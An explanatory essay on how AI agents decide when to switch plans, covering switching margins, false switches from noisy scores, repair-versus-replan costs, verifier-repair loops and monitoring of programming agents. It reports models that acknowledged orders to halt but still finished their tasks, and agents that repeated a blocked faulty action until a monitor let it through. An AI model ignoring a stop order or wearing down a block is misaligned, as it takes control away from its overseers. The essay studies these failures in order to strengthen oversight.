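A language model can write ten alternative plans as easily as one, and having more alternatives makes false switches much more likely. The agent compares its current plan with the highest-scoring alternative, which often ranks first because its score is the most overestimated.

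Suppose an evaluator marks plans out of 100, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The incumbent and all k challengers are equally good, and switching costs nothing. The chance that the best challenger appears better by at least h is

1 − ∫ φ(x)·Φ(x + h/s)^k dx,

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, x is the incumbent's own error divided by s, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ is the probability below a given value. The integral runs over all values of x. For each one, Φ(x + h/s)^k is the chance that all k challengers fall short of the margin.

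| Challengers | No margin | h = 10 | h = 15 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 24% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 95% | 45% | 16% | 3.1% |

If an agent reconsiders 50 times during a task with a margin of 15, it makes about one false switch when it writes one new challenger each time, and about five when it writes ten. With ten challengers, the margin has to rise to about 20 to bring the number of false switches back down to about one.

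The highest-scoring of ten equally good plans scores 7.7 points too high on average. The agent can remove this bias by using the first round of scores only to pick a challenger, then scoring that challenger and the incumbent again. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the chance of a false switch with a margin of 15 returns to 1.7 per cent, however many challengers there were. But the errors may not be independent. For example, a language model that overrates long plans will probably overrate the same long plan again.

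The agent needs to re-score its current plan when comparing it with a new one. If it picked the current plan as the best of ten and still uses the score from that time, the plan has an accidental advantage of 7.7 points, which makes the real margin wider than h.

### Testing the lemma's assumptions

What follows is an inference from the proof of the finite-switching lemma, not a published result about language-model agents.

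The lemma assumes a fixed number of candidates, m, which an agent that writes new plans does not have. With a margin of h = 0.5 and a fiftyfold rise in the signal, the lemma limits the agent to 32 switches among three candidates and 3,195 among 300. The limit keeps growing if the number of plans does.

The switching can then continue forever even when a good plan exists. Suppose the agent scores each plan by adding up its failures, starting from 1, and uses a proportional margin of 0.5. One plan would work, but early mishaps have raised its score to 2. The agent leaves its current plan when that plan's score reaches 1.5 and writes another, which starts at 1. If the new plans keep failing, the agent will keep replacing them and never return to the one that works, because a new plan always has a lower score.

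**Scores that never fall.** The algorithm above uses forecasts, which can rise and fall as the agent learns more. Even with two plans and perfect forecasts, the agent will switch whenever the plans' relative value crosses the whole band, as the thermostat does when someone keeps opening and closing a window.

An agent's scores don't always change continuously. They can jump when it receives a new message or a result from a tool. The limit on the number of switches still holds, because the proof requires the outgoing candidate's signal to be at least 1 + h times the new one's, and a jump past the threshold also satisfies that condition. The limit on accumulated error no longer holds, because one jump can take the current candidate's signal far beyond the threshold before the agent can react.

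**Positive starting scores.** A designer can meet this condition by adding a constant to every score. An additive margin does not need it.

The switching stops only if at least one candidate's score stays bounded, meaning that some plan would stop accumulating failures. If the task is impossible, or the agent has not thought of a workable plan, it may keep switching.

A supervisor can test all its models against the plant's output, whichever controller is running. A plan that an AI agent has not tried produces no outcomes to test, so its score is only a forecast. The lemma still limits switching if an unused plan's record stays constant, since a constant record never falls. But a low score for an untried plan does not show that the plan fits the situation. The agent has to try it to find out, much like a supervisor that tries controllers in a fixed order.

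The current plan's low error score may also be misleading. In adaptive control, detectability ensures that when the prediction error is small, the rest of the system stays under control. An agent has no such assurance, because it could delete the wrong files without receiving an error message, and the plan's record would still show no errors.

### Restoring part of the guarantee

A designer can recover the limit on switching by giving the agent a fixed shortlist and basing its decisions on accumulated evidence. Suppose the agent writes four plans at the start and counts each plan's failures. It switches when the current plan has at least two more failures than the best alternative. If one plan never fails more than three times, the additive form of the lemma limits the agent to

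1 + 4 + 4 × 3/2 = 11

switches, however long the task lasts. The agent could use forecasts to choose the shortlist and the failure counts to move within it.

The shortlist may not contain a workable plan, though, and the agent may need to write new plans when circumstances change. The count of switches starts again with each new shortlist, so the total stays finite only if the number of shortlists does.

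A simpler option is a switch budget, a fixed number of switches for the whole task. Howard suggests a version of this for his robot, with a limit on accepted changes in each period. A budget for the whole task limits switching no matter how the scores change or how many plans the agent writes. But it does not help the agent choose well, and an agent that uses up its budget on false switches is stuck with its last plan unless it can stop and ask a person for help.

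| Design | What it restores | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shortlist | A fixed number of candidates | No plan on the list works |
| Accumulated evidence | Scores that never fall | Old failures count after their cause has gone |
| Switch budget | A firm limit on switches | The agent ends with a bad plan |

### A minimum time between switches

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, by Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu, addresses the question by looking at how fast scores change. The paper treats an AI agent as part of a control loop, in which the agent may adjust controllers, switch between them, call tools or change the system's goal.

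In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two modes. A positive score favours mode 1 and a negative one favours mode 2. The agent changes to mode 1 when the score reaches h and to mode 2 when it falls to −h. Between two switches, the score has to cross the whole band, a distance of 2h. If it can't change faster than M per second, the crossing takes at least

2h/M

seconds. With h = 0.3 and M = 0.1, the agent can switch no more than once every six seconds. The width of the band may vary with the state of the system, in which case h is its smallest half-width.

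Whether six seconds is long enough depends on what else the agent is doing. Eslami and Yu describe a stability budget that all the agent's activities share. The system settles at a certain rate if it stays in one mode. Changes to the controller's parameters, changes of goal and delays each subtract from this rate. Switching between controllers and rearranging the agent's workflow each subtract ln μ/τa, as in the average dwell-time condition, so they subtract more when they happen more often. The system is stable if the settling rate exceeds the sum of these subtractions.

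Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with two modes, each stable on its own. They chose these values for the two runs:

| Part of the budget | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Settling rate | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Parameter changes | −0.120 | −2.800 |
| Delay | −0.075 | −0.500 |
| Switching | −0.197 | −1.971 |
| Remainder | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The system settled in the stable run and diverged in the unstable one, as the remainders predicted. In the unstable run, however, the parameter changes alone used more than four times the available budget. That run would have failed the condition even without switching, so it does not show that switching caused the divergence. Both runs also imposed a minimum time between switches directly instead of using a hysteresis band, so they tested the budget but not the margin.

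A separate set of simulations varied only the time between switches and the delay. With no delay, the theory requires an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable near that value. Longer delays required slower switching, as the formula predicts. With the same constants, the formula gives a minimum average of 7.2 seconds for a delay of 0.2 seconds. An agent that spends longer reasoning or waiting for tools may therefore have to switch less often to keep the system stable.

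These results are most useful when an agent chooses controllers for a physical system, because an engineer can then measure how quickly the system settles and how much a switch disturbs it. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary constants may be hard to establish for a language model.

For an agent that plans a trip or writes software, some of the constants may not exist. A half-written program does not settle towards equilibrium when the agent leaves it alone, so it has no settling rate. There may be no finite M either. If an evaluator's score can jump from 40 to 80 after one message, it can cross the whole band at once, and the margin does not guarantee a minimum time between switches.

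### A price on changing the plan

The same margin applies to every switch, but replacing one hotel booking disrupts a traveller's arrangements less than rebuilding the whole trip. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, instead penalises each changed step.

In his model, a disruption damages a fraction d of a plan with n steps. Repair has a computing cost of c_R(d), leaves the plan worse than the best one available by Δ(d), and changes a fraction δ_R(d) of its steps. Replanning costs c_P, finds the best plan and changes a fraction δ_P. Each changed step also costs σ, the "stability price", because people or other agents may have relied on the old plan. Repair is better than replanning if

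c_R(d) + Δ(d) + σ·n·δ_R(d) < c_P + σ·n·δ_P.

Only the left side grows with the damage, so the agent should repair the plan when the damage is below some level and replan when it is above that level. If neither option is worthwhile, the agent should abandon the goal.

Tewari's baseline has n = 30, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R = 6d^1.2, Δ = 8d^1.5 and δ_R = 0.25d. When half the plan is damaged, the costs are as follows:

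| Cost | Repair | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Lost quality | 2.8 | 0 |
| Total with no stability price | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Changed steps at 0.25 each | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Total with the stability price | 6.4 | 9.0 |

Replanning has the lower total without the stability penalty, but repair does once the penalty is included. The two totals are equal at damage d = 0.32 with no penalty and at d = 0.65 with a penalty of 0.25. If the penalty is above about 0.67, repair has the lower total at any level of damage.

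The damage includes every step that depends on a failed one, so it varies with the structure of the plan. If each of the 30 steps depends on all the steps before it, a failure at step 1 damages the whole plan and a failure at step 30 damages only that step. The agent should then replan after a failure in any of the first 21 steps if there is no stability penalty, but only in the first 11 if the penalty is 0.25. If the steps are independent, one failure damages a thirtieth of the plan, and repair is better with or without the penalty.

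The stability price matters more when the planning cost is low. Cutting the planning cost from 3 to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 0.32 to 0.06 with no stability price, but only from 0.65 to 0.50 with a stability price of 0.25. If the planning cost falls to zero and there is no stability price, the agent should replan after every disruption. Tewari concludes that, in this limit, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it.

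### Waiting, repairing and rebuilding

Tewari also models a long task in which small disruptions accumulate. The plan still works but fits the situation less and less well, and the agent can carry on, repair the plan, replan or give up. If every revision carries a fixed penalty, carrying on is best over some range of mismatch between the plan and the situation. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis, because the agent keeps following a plan that it would not choose if it were starting again. Like a firm that waits before investing, the agent has a reason to wait even when it knows the exact value of each option.

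In the model, each repair adds to the effort of running a plan, for instance because later changes have to work around earlier ones. Tewari calls this accumulated extra effort "patch debt". At first the agent repairs the plan because this takes less effort than replanning. If the patch debt can grow large enough to outweigh the effort saved, the agent eventually replaces the plan and the debt returns to zero. Some repairs simplify a plan, but the model does not allow for them.

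In 22 of the 25 versions of the model that Tewari solved numerically, more frequent disruptions widened the range in which the agent should wait rather than revise its plan. A repaired plan doesn't stay in good condition for long when disruptions are frequent, so a prompt repair is worth less.

Tewari ran no experiments with agents. His numerical checks confirm that the results follow from the assumptions but do not show that real agents have these costs. He chose the baseline values without fitting them to data, so 0.32 and 0.65 are illustrations, not recommended settings. He makes only a qualitative comparison between the model and the travel-planning results of Yuan and colleagues. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject.

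### Is a margin necessary if the agent counts its costs?

An agent that already subtracts the cost of switching may seem to need no further margin, because any h above zero makes it refuse some switches whose gain exceeds their cost.

This is correct if the scores are exact and the cost includes the chance that the agent will soon want to switch back. In the server example, the cube-root rule derived the whole band from the cost of a move and the movement of prices. An agent that made the same calculation would wait for the right moment without anyone setting h separately. If the margin already includes the switching cost and the designer also subtracts that cost, the agent will be too reluctant to switch.

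It may be hard to estimate how switching affects control effort. In *Intermittent Control Is Not Diluted Control*, Ziegler (2026) made a simulated agent alternate between responding before a disturbance and responding after it. The agent needed about half a per cent less control effort than the average of the two modes, although Ziegler had expected switching to require more. She imposed the switches regardless of how well each mode was doing, so the experiment does not test a margin.

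Errors in the scores are another reason for an agent to require a margin before switching plans. Suppose the true quality of plans varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the evaluator's errors have the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed. Half the variance in the scores then comes from error, so a new plan that scores 8 points higher than the current one is only 4 points better on average. If switching loses 4 points, the agent should require a lead of 8 points in the scores.

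More generally, if v is the standard deviation of true quality, s that of the errors and S the switching cost, the required lead is

S·(1 + s²/v²).

The extra margin is therefore S·s²/v². If plans differ less in quality, with v = 2.5, the required lead rises from 8 points to 20.

This calculation also corrects for choosing the best of many challengers, as long as the agent knows v and s and the errors are independent. An agent that discounted its scores in this way would not need a separate margin h. A designer who does not know how much of the variation in scores is error can use a fixed margin as a cruder substitute.

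Noise alone does not justify a margin. If switching loses nothing, the formula gives a margin of zero, because moving back and forth between two equally good plans does no harm. In practice, a switch nearly always wastes something, if only the time needed to undo half-finished work.

Tewari points out that a revision can be the best choice by the agent's own measure and still impose some of these costs on people the agent's calculation leaves out. A manager who has approved the old plan may have to read and approve the new one, and a colleague may have arranged her week around the old one.

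A margin would make the agent take some account of the burden its changes create, but a fixed margin h is the same for a small edit as for a complete rewrite. A penalty for each changed step is better suited to a burden that grows with the size of the change. If the manager needs an hour to approve any new version, however little has changed, a fixed penalty is more accurate.

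## What would the margin cost an AI agent in responsiveness?

A margin delays an agent most when its plan gets worse slowly. It adds little or no delay when the plan fails suddenly and completely, because the alternative is then better by more than the margin. Some events, such as an order to stop, should make the agent switch regardless of the margin.

### One agent with three margins

Suppose an agent spends an eight-hour day converting a company's documents to a new format. It has two tools, A and B, and each normally converts 10 documents a minute. The agent starts with A. Every ten minutes it estimates both speeds and switches if the other tool seems faster by at least h documents a minute (or by any amount, if h is zero). Each switch takes three minutes, long enough to convert 30 documents. These numbers are illustrative.

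One thing goes wrong on each of four days:

- On Monday, both tools work normally, but each speed estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 document a minute. The estimates are exact on the other days.
- On Tuesday, A slows by 1 document a minute every hour for five hours, then stays at half speed.
- On Wednesday, A stops working just after a comparison.
- On Thursday, halfway through the day and just after a comparison, the manager withdraws permission to use A because it sends documents to an outside company. The agent treats this as one more consideration and takes 3 documents a minute off A's score.

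| Event | No margin | h = 2 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score | About 24 switches, 720 documents lost | About 4 switches, 110 lost | No switches, none lost |
| Slow decline | 1 switch after 10 minutes, 31 lost | 1 switch after 2 hours, 150 lost | No switch, 1,650 lost |
| Sudden failure | 1 switch after 10 minutes, 130 lost | The same | The same |
| New instruction | 1 switch after 10 minutes, 100 sent without permission | The same | No switch, 2,400 sent without permission |

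Over the first three days, the agent loses about 390 documents with the moderate margin, 880 with no margin and 1,780 with the large one. This ranking depends on how often each event happens. If there were ten slow declines for every noisy day, the agent would lose the fewest documents with no margin.

After the sudden failure, the delay comes entirely from the ten minutes between comparisons. But B's lead can never exceed 10 documents a minute, so an agent with a larger margin would stay with a tool that had stopped working.

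### Events that should bypass the margin

On Thursday, the agent kept scoring a tool it was no longer allowed to use. A larger penalty would have solved the problem that day, but any fixed penalty would be too small if the margin were large enough or the tool fast enough.

An agent should abandon its plan regardless of the margin if the plan has become impossible or would violate a constraint such as a spending limit, if someone has withdrawn a necessary permission, or if a person tells it to stop. These events change which options are allowed, so the agent shouldn't weigh them against the value of its current plan. Before every action, it should check that its plan is still allowed, and it should use the margin only to choose among allowed plans. If no plan is allowed, it should stop and ask.

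Only some new instructions belong in this group. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents by interrupting them with additions, revisions and retractions. If a traveller says she no longer wants a hotel, the agent should stop booking one immediately. If she asks for a parking space as well, the current plan may still be allowed, and the agent can re-score it against the alternatives as usual.

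An agent that leaves a plan can also keep part of it. In simulated runs, *Revisable by Design* (2026) compared restarting completely with undoing only the steps from the first conflict onwards. For a 60-step plan, restarting wasted about 40 steps, while selective undoing wasted about one.

A bypass brings back the risk of chattering if false alarms can trigger it. An agent that treats every time-out as proof that a tool is unusable will switch about as often as one with no margin. A temporary error should therefore lower the tool's score, while a confirmed shutdown should trigger the bypass. An agent that is ordered to stop should usually obey first and check afterwards, because an unnecessary pause tends to waste less than an unwanted action.

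Language models do not reliably obey orders to halt. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and told them to halt after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. They did not mention the order when it appeared in the output of a command. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of trials with the same setup.

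Munirathinam then had the program that runs the agent check for the order and end the session. This worked in all 120 trials with six models, whereas the models stopped voluntarily in only 23 per cent of trials on the same task. The agents had no switching margin, the task was harmless and the models are now old, but the comparison is a good reason to put the bypass in the surrounding program. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, unfinished work is also never a reason to continue after a halt, although the agent may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state.

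### Two effects on human oversight

A margin keeps an agent closer to the plan people approved. On the noisy Monday, a manager who has to approve each change of tool gets about 24 requests without a margin and about four when h is 2. With fewer requests, she can give each one more attention and more easily predict what the agent will be doing an hour later.

The same margin can hide a problem from the manager. On Tuesday, with h = 6, the agent works at half speed for the last three hours and never switches. If it reports only its switches, she hears nothing about this. It should also report how far ahead the best alternative is. A message that B had led by 5 documents a minute since early afternoon would let her overrule the margin.

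A margin also doesn't limit how far a plan can move from the approved version over many revisions. If each revision replaces 3 steps of a 30-step plan, ten revisions can replace every step the manager approved, even if each one cleared the margin. To detect this, the program has to compare the plan with the last version a person approved, not with the previous version.

Tewari's penalty for each changed step likewise protects the approved plan but can prolong a bad one.

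### Experiments with a margin for replacing solutions

No published study appears to have varied a switching margin in deployed language-model agents. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes a planning program that requires a minimum improvement of 0.01 for a revision and a three-turn wait between revisions. However, it reports varying only a confidence threshold that determines when the program consults a language model.

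*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It studied loops in which a verifier checks a solution and a repairer rewrites it. Both make mistakes, so a repair can ruin a correct solution. The verifier voted eight times on each version. Under a rule called VRR-Guard, a new version replaced the current one only if it received at least δ more votes.

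Wu and colleagues tried every margin from 0 to 8 votes by replaying saved runs in seven settings. A margin of 5 was the most robust, and was never more than 4 percentage points behind the best margin for a setting. These are the shares of final solutions that were correct in four of the settings:

| Setting | No repair | Always repair five times | VRR-Guard, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, normal conditions | 74% | 88% | 81% |
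| Qwen 3B, misled repairer | 70% | 12% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, misled repairer | 51% | 5% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, misled repairer | 80% | 6% | 79% |

The misled repairers did so much damage because they worked from an altered copy of the problem. Under normal conditions, repairs mostly helped, and VRR-Guard's caution left it about 7 points behind simply accepting five repairs.

The margin mattered most with Llama, whose verifier approved 39 per cent of correct solutions and 36 per cent of incorrect ones. There, picking the version with the most votes, without requiring a margin, gave a result 45 points lower than VRR-Guard's. In the other settings, the margin changed the result by −4 to +8 points.

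In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced a model to keep revising its repairs to 30 programs. The share of correct repairs fell from 82 per cent after one revision to 67 per cent after two, although the share that had been correct at some point rose to 85 per cent. A rule that kept the earlier version until there was strong evidence for a new one could have preserved some of the correct repairs.

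Neither experiment measures how quickly an agent with a margin responds to a change. VRR-Guard chose among saved versions, and delaying the choice lost nothing while the loop was running.

A second rule from Wu and colleagues, VRR-Stop, provides some evidence on this point. It estimates the probability b that the current solution is correct. If a repair fixes an incorrect solution with probability α and ruins a correct one with probability β, one more repair changes the chance of a correct solution by

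(1 − b)·α − b·β.

The agent should therefore stop repairing once b reaches α/(α + β). For Qwen 3B under normal conditions, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, so the agent should continue until it is 95 per cent sure the solution is correct. With the misled repairer, α was 0.320 and β was 0.786, so it should stop at 29 per cent. In that setting, VRR-Stop ended with 72 per cent of solutions correct, compared with 12 per cent after five compulsory repairs. Its 2-point lead over making no repairs could be due to chance.

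In another test, repairs raised the share of correct solutions from 45 to 87 per cent over two rounds. The repairer then began to receive misleading problems, and by round six the share had fallen to 12 per cent. VRR-Stop finished at 69 per cent, much better than continuing to repair, but its values of α and β came from the first round and so did not account for the change.

### Designs that respond sooner

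An agent can use a different margin in each direction, so that it enters a cautious mode quickly and leaves it slowly. For example, it might stop editing a database when 5 per cent of its requests fail, and resume only when the rate drops below 1 per cent. Stopping quickly protects the data from a sudden fault, and the gap between the thresholds keeps the agent from switching rapidly back and forth. But if 2 per cent of requests fail even on a normal day, the agent will never resume editing once it has stopped.

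Wu and colleagues propose an extreme version. The program switches from VRR-Stop to the more cautious VRR-Guard when the evidence is too weak, and it does not switch back during the task. They tested the two rules separately but did not test the automatic switch between them.

**The margin can shrink as measurements accumulate.** If the document agent averages n independent measurements of each tool's speed, the typical error in the difference is √(2/n) documents a minute. A margin of twice this error is 2.8 after one measurement of each tool and 0.7 after 16. The agent is cautious at first but can eventually act on a steady advantage too small to meet a fixed margin of 2.

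Old measurements slow the agent's response if the tools change. The margin also shrinks when all the measurements share a bias, which makes the agent more likely to act on a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues had a related problem when they estimated how often Llama's verifier rejected correct solutions. They estimated 27 per cent from 120 samples and 8 per cent from 300, but the true rate was 61 per cent.

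**Scheduled reviews** let a person or a stronger model examine the plan at fixed intervals, even if no alternative has cleared the margin. They catch slow declines, but a fault may go unnoticed until the next review, and each review may disrupt a plan that was working.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared scheduled reviews with LivePlan, an addition to SWE-agent that intervenes only when it detects a problem. LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect signs such as repeated actions, an untested fix that the agent is about to submit, or a long run in one phase of the work, with a threshold of seven steps. A stronger language model then suggests the next step, at most once every five steps. Between these calls, the agent receives standard advice.

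One alternative consulted the same advisor every five steps. Another, called SAGE, examined a complete attempt, wrote a new plan and started again. The table shows the share of software problems solved in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. The last two columns add up the results for all three models, counting only runs in which the method intervened:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | Solutions gained | Solutions lost |
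|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% | – | – |
| New plan and restart | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% | 63 | 60 |
| Review every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 92 | 11 |

Scheduled reviews gained slightly more new solutions than LivePlan but lost four times as many old ones. In one failed run, the agent had just found the faulty code when the advisor told it to keep searching. Five steps later the advisor suggested a fix, but the agent had already decided to finish.

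Some of these differences are due to chance, since the same agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. On problems where two unaided runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's lead over scheduled reviews was 3.2 points with DeepSeek, 0.5 with Gemini and 2.1 with MiniMax. LivePlan has no switching margin, so the experiment concerns when to intervene, not how much better a new plan should be before the agent switches to it.

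An agent can also review its plan when its surroundings have changed enough. The system in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) compares the current situation with the one in which it made the plan, and replans when the difference passes a threshold. The threshold has the same weakness as a margin, because changes below it do not trigger a review.

An agent can be allowed a limited number of switches before it hands over to a person. The limit prevents endless loops, which *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a new class of failure in agents. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) reports that most software repair systems use a fixed and often arbitrary limit, and that further repairs help less after the first few rounds. A low limit may therefore lose little on such tasks.

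An agent with a limit on switches could use them up before it really needs one. Suppose the document agent has no margin and a limit of five switches a day. On the noisy Monday, it would typically reach the limit after about 100 minutes. Because it started the day with A, the fifth switch leaves it with B. If B then fails at noon and the manager is away for an hour, the agent loses 600 documents. If B is instead sending documents to the wrong company, the agent sends 600 more while it waits for her. Stopping, or leaving a plan that is no longer allowed, should therefore never count towards the limit, and the agent should wait in a safe state until someone replies.

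Referral also takes up people's time. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) warns that sending developers software fixes that are unlikely to work wastes their review time. A margin reduces referrals because fewer false switches count toward the limit that triggers them.

LivePlan instead limits how many times in a row it can block a seriously faulty action, such as submitting an untested fix. After five blocks, it lets the action through so that the agent does not get stuck. Liu and colleagues found that some agents repeated the fault until they reached the limit. This may be acceptable for an untested fix that a person will review later, but if someone has forbidden the action, the program should keep blocking it and call a person.
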